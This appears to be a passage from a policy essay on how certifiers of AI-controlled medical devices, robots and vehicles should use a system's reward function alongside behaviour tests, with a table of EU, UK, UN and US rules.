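| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | General software documentation |
| AI Act, for medical devices | Law in force, with these duties from August 2028 | The file must state what the system is designed to optimise for |
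| EU Machinery Regulation | Law in force, mostly applying from January 2027 | On request, through the code or logic of safety-related software |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, awaiting the end of the objection period | Possibly through the safety case and audit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | Possibly through the company's safety information |
| US federal vehicle law | Binding now | Mainly through an investigation after sale |
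| UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 13482 | Voluntary | Only if the developer includes it in the evidence |

Certifiers have good reasons to judge a machine only by its behaviour. Its behaviour is what hurts a patient or passenger, and very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. A shaping term that rewards a robot for entering doorways may alarm a reader even though it doesn't change what the robot does. A reward that looks acceptable can also give false confidence, as with the simulated jet that sometimes flew too low even though its altitude rule was correct.

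It would also be unfair if certifiers required only that people be able to read a system's objective. A company with a seven-term formula would have to defend each weight, while a competitor whose system copied human drivers directly would have no reward to show. This could push developers towards designs that are harder to inspect. Companies would also have to trust the assessor with valuable trade secrets, and many authorities may lack staff who can tell a harmless reward from a dangerous one.

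However, behaviour tests cover only a sample of situations and can easily miss a rare fault. Reading the objective can show a certifier where to look for one. For example, someone who read the reward tree for the pole-balancing cart might have thought to start a test at the edge of the track.

The objective also matters when the surroundings change. In the tea example, a certifier who tested only the first flat would have no reason to prefer either reward, but one who could read the rewards might notice that only one accounts for the dog. This argument is strongest when makers sell a product into many different homes or retrain it after sale.

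The AI Act falls between the two. The provider records the objective in the file at the start. A notified body can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess compliance and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets and keeps most assessments manageable. But a faulty reward function may pass every ordinary test, leaving the notified body with no obvious reason to look further.

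Certifiers would do better to examine the objective before choosing the tests. They could request the objective the developer used, including any rewards used only in training, and its scores for the named hazards. This information would help them choose which situations to test, and the product would pass or fail on its behaviour in those situations. Developers without an explicit reward would face more behaviour tests, which would reduce the advantage of having no reward to disclose.

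Under this approach, a certifier could reject a product or request more evidence because of what a readable objective shows, but could never approve a product on that basis alone. For the feeding arm with the faulty tree, the certifier would see that a level spoon behind the head earns 10 points and start several tests with the spoon already past the lips. If a separate limit stopped the arm in every test, the certifier might accept that hazard as controlled and still require the developer to correct the tree.
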